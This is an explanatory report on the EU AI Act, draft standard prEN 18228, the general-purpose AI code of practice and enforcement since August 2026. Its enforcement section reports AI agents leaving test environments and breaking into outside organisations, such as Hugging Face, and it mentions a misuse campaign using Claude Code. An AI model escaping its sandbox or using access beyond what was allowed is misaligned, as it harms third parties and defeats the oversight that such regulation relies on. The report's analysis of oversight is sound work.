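### Separate rules for systems and models

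The Act has one set of duties for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. The strictest duties for AI systems apply to those classed as "high-risk", which include programs that rank job applicants and the safety parts of products such as lifts. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that sells it under its own name) has to manage the risks from both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for these systems in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

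The model inside the system may come from another company. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

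| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A program that ranks job applicants | The model behind a chatbot |
| Who has the strictest duties | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Supporting document | Harmonised standards, still in preparation | A code of practice, published in July 2025 |
| Legal advantage of following it | Presumption of conformity, once the EU cites the standard | An accepted way to show compliance, but no presumption |
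| When the duties apply | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Some products fall outside both groups. The voice model that fraudsters used to impersonate executives is meant for making audiobooks and dubbing films, so it probably isn't a high-risk system. Training it would probably take far fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer would mainly have to follow the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the rules require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. A mark in an audio file wouldn't help a clerk who hears the voice over the phone.

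### How the draft risk standard deals with misuse

The draft risk standard, prEN 18228, is for providers of AI systems. The provider first describes the system's intended purpose and then looks for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard covers in its own clause. CEN-CENELEC add to the Act's definition of such misuse that the provider should consider how all types of relevant users behave, whether the misuse is intentional or not.

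A busy manager might use the recruitment program's rankings to decide which staff to dismiss, although nobody has tested the program for that. Another manager might keep changing the criteria until applicants over 50 drop down the list. Only the second manager is deliberately causing harm, but the provider has to consider both cases. The rejected applicants count as "affected" people under the draft, even though they never use the program.

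The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, such as privacy. Interference counts even if the person never learns about it or suffers no further loss. A fake sexual image therefore fits this definition much better than the one in Guide 51. Financial loss fits less well, because damage to property counts only if it can lead to injury or interference with fundamental rights. If a system helped someone steal from a company, the system's provider might argue that the standard doesn't cover the theft.

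After identifying the hazards, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm and compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk. The standard requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable level. If the recruitment program ranks 500,000 applicants a year, one provider might accept that misuse will wrongly exclude one applicant in 10,000, or 50 people a year, while another accepts one in 1,000, or 500 people. A provider can't simply pick a convenient number, because the draft has clauses on how to set and update the criteria and annexes on evidence and fundamental rights. But both limits are measurable, and the standard contains no figure that an auditor could use to accept one and reject the other, though discrimination law might rule out both.

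If the risk is too high, the provider applies a "hierarchy of risk control" in the order set out in Article 9 of the Act, illustrated here with the manager who wants to exclude older applicants.

| Order | Kind of control | Example | Likely effect on the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove or reduce the risk through design | Hide birth dates and graduation years from the program | Makes it harder to exclude people by age, though long careers still give a clue |
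| 2 | Add protective measures against the remaining risk | Alert a reviewer when someone repeatedly changes the criteria | May expose the manager |
| 3 | Give information and training | Explain in the manual that the program must not be used this way | Very little |

The hierarchy is particularly useful against deliberate misuse, because a provider that relied on the manual would start with the control that is easiest to ignore. The whole approach is much easier to apply to a recruitment program, whose intended purpose can be stated in a sentence, than to a general chatbot.

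### Why the EU wanted its own standards

Unlike ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001, prEN 18228 requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk from a particular system is acceptable for the people it could harm. The provider's legal costs and lost sales are not part of that judgment.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products so that they comply with the law. The European Commission asked for a new standard for this, EN 18286, because it says the goals and definitions of the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, don't match the Act's requirement. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could probably reuse many of its records, but the certificate alone wouldn't show that a high-risk system, such as a recruitment program, meets the Act's requirements.

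Draft EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025, about six months before CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard, prEN 18228. Germany's consultation on the risk standard ended on 11 November 2026, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The Commission will then check whether the standard reflects the Act before deciding whether to cite it in the Official Journal. There is no sign that the Commission has cited either standard yet.

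The EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. If prEN 18228 comes out on time, providers of recruitment systems will have about eight months to adapt to the final text. The Commission's review will take up some of that time, so they may have to start work before they know whether the standard will give them a presumption of conformity.

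### The code's steps for assessing risk

The code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

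The full text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework, much like those frontier developers already publish. The framework must include a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models.

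For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three largely concern misuse, while loss of control concerns models that act against people's wishes. The company must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights. Sexual images of real people could qualify, but only if the company decides the risk is systemic. The four main areas in xAI's 2026 framework match the code's four risks.

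Suppose a developer is assessing the cyber offence risk of a new programming model. It writes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital. It studies past attacks and rival models, interviews security experts and tests its own model. Some of the tests must be open-ended so that they can reveal unexpected abilities. The developer then uses this evidence to map how the gang's use of the model could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. These estimates can be numbers or words such as "unlikely" and "high". A developer with little data can use words instead of inventing a percentage, but its estimate will be harder to check.

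The developer also has to define risk tiers based on measurable abilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must include a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, safeguards that people might get past, and improvements after the assessment. For example, the next tier might start when a model completes 30% of a set of simulated attacks without human help, and the new model might complete 22%. If the developer's earlier models did ten points better in customers' hands than in tests, a ten-point margin would bring the result to 32%, and the developer should prepare as if the model had reached the tier.

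A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model, withhold it or take it off the market. This is firmer than NIST's second draft, which has no practice on setting thresholds. But the signatory still defines the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so a developer that set the next tier at 50% could release the same model with fewer protections. It would have to explain that choice to the AI Office.

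### Safeguards, security and reports

The code requires safeguards that can resist jailbreaks and harmful retraining and that suit the way the company plans to release the model. A developer of an open-weight model therefore has to be much more certain of its safeguards before release. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, giving access only to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first, but a company may choose different measures.

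To protect the weights from theft, a signatory names the kinds of attacker it wants to stop, including outsiders and its own staff, and adds suitable security. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief could download the better one. Open models have been catching up in hacking fast enough that a closed model could become exempt within a year of its release, if they also overtook it in other abilities. The exemption makes sense for a single stolen model, but one company can lower the security required of others by publishing its weights.

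The duties continue after release. Signatories must monitor how people use their models. Suggested methods include collecting reports of rule-breaking, offering rewards for reporting flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed. Evaluators can use these versions to test what a criminal could do after a successful jailbreak. Signatories can't sue evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

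Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the results of all relevant tests and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each one. These samples make it harder to hide a badly designed test behind a good score. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if a serious incident undermines the report's reasoning. In some cases the AI Office may accept an interim report and allow up to 15 business days for the full one.

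Signatories also have deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The time starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or theft of the weights | 5 days |
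| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadlines would apply to a case like the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, if the break-ins were serious enough. They are less useful for ordinary fraud, where the developer may never learn that a victim lost money.

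### Who signed, and why models have no standard yet

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including IBM, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as the largest American developers other than Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2026) points out in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that Meta is the main exception among leading Western companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develop some of the best open-weight models, aren't on the list either. Companies that offer models in the EU without signing must find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

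The AI Office chairs the signatories' taskforce, which is meant to help them apply the code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release testing by helping companies monitor their models and assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could reveal kinds of misuse that testers didn't think of.

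The Commission could have asked for harmonised standards for models as well. According to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, it is delaying them to test the code first. The delay is sensible for now because testing methods and safeguards are changing so quickly that a standard could be out of date before the committees finished it. However, it means that model developers can't get a presumption of conformity, and companies that dislike the code have no official alternative. The code also needs regular revision to stay current, and its chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

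### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, providers can be fined for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

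The AI Office also enforces some of the rules for AI systems when the same company provides the system and the underlying model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok on X would fit both descriptions. National authorities handle most other systems.

The first reported use of the new powers was a set of information requests to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, described in September in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

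These cases began with incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's Claude models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

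No customer had used these agents to attack anyone, so the cases concern loss of control rather than misuse. The Act exempts research, and in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asks whether it covers models that escape from test environments at all. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. The answer could also affect misuse, because if the exemption covers all testing before release, the AI Office might be unable to act when a developer poorly protects an unreleased hacking model against theft.

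### Objections from industry and civil society

Technology companies complain that the Act slows innovation and makes them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks late, but suggests the delay might be worth it. The complaint about paperwork has some merit, since reporting alone doesn't prevent jailbreaks. But without the test results and samples, the AI Office would have to rely on the developer's assurance that its safeguards work.

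The burden also depends on how many companies must follow the strictest rules, which the chapter's chairs assumed would be only five to 15. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest it. This would reduce the burden without weakening the rules for the models most likely to enable new kinds of misuse.

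Supporters think the code will make developers' practices safer, a prediction made in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Some evidence suggests the code has influenced what companies assess, since OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in the framework it wrote partly for the code but not in its main one. It's much harder to tell whether this influence has prevented any misuse.

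Civil-society groups worry about which risks the AI Office will examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that it must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyber offence and loss of control, and should also check whether developers have properly considered fundamental rights and risks to society. The investigations reported so far give her reason for concern. The usual reply is that the AI Office has few experts and should start with the most severe dangers, which is reasonable for weapons and large cyberattacks. However, the Grok case shows that less catastrophic misuse can still affect a very large number of people within days. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators, which could help with such cases.

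More staff would make it easier to cover both kinds of risk. In July 2025, the chapter's chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, as at the UK's AI Security Institute, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which the AI Office has since opened. Employees who know that a developer is ignoring misuse can now report it confidentially, but the AI Office still needs enough experts to investigate.
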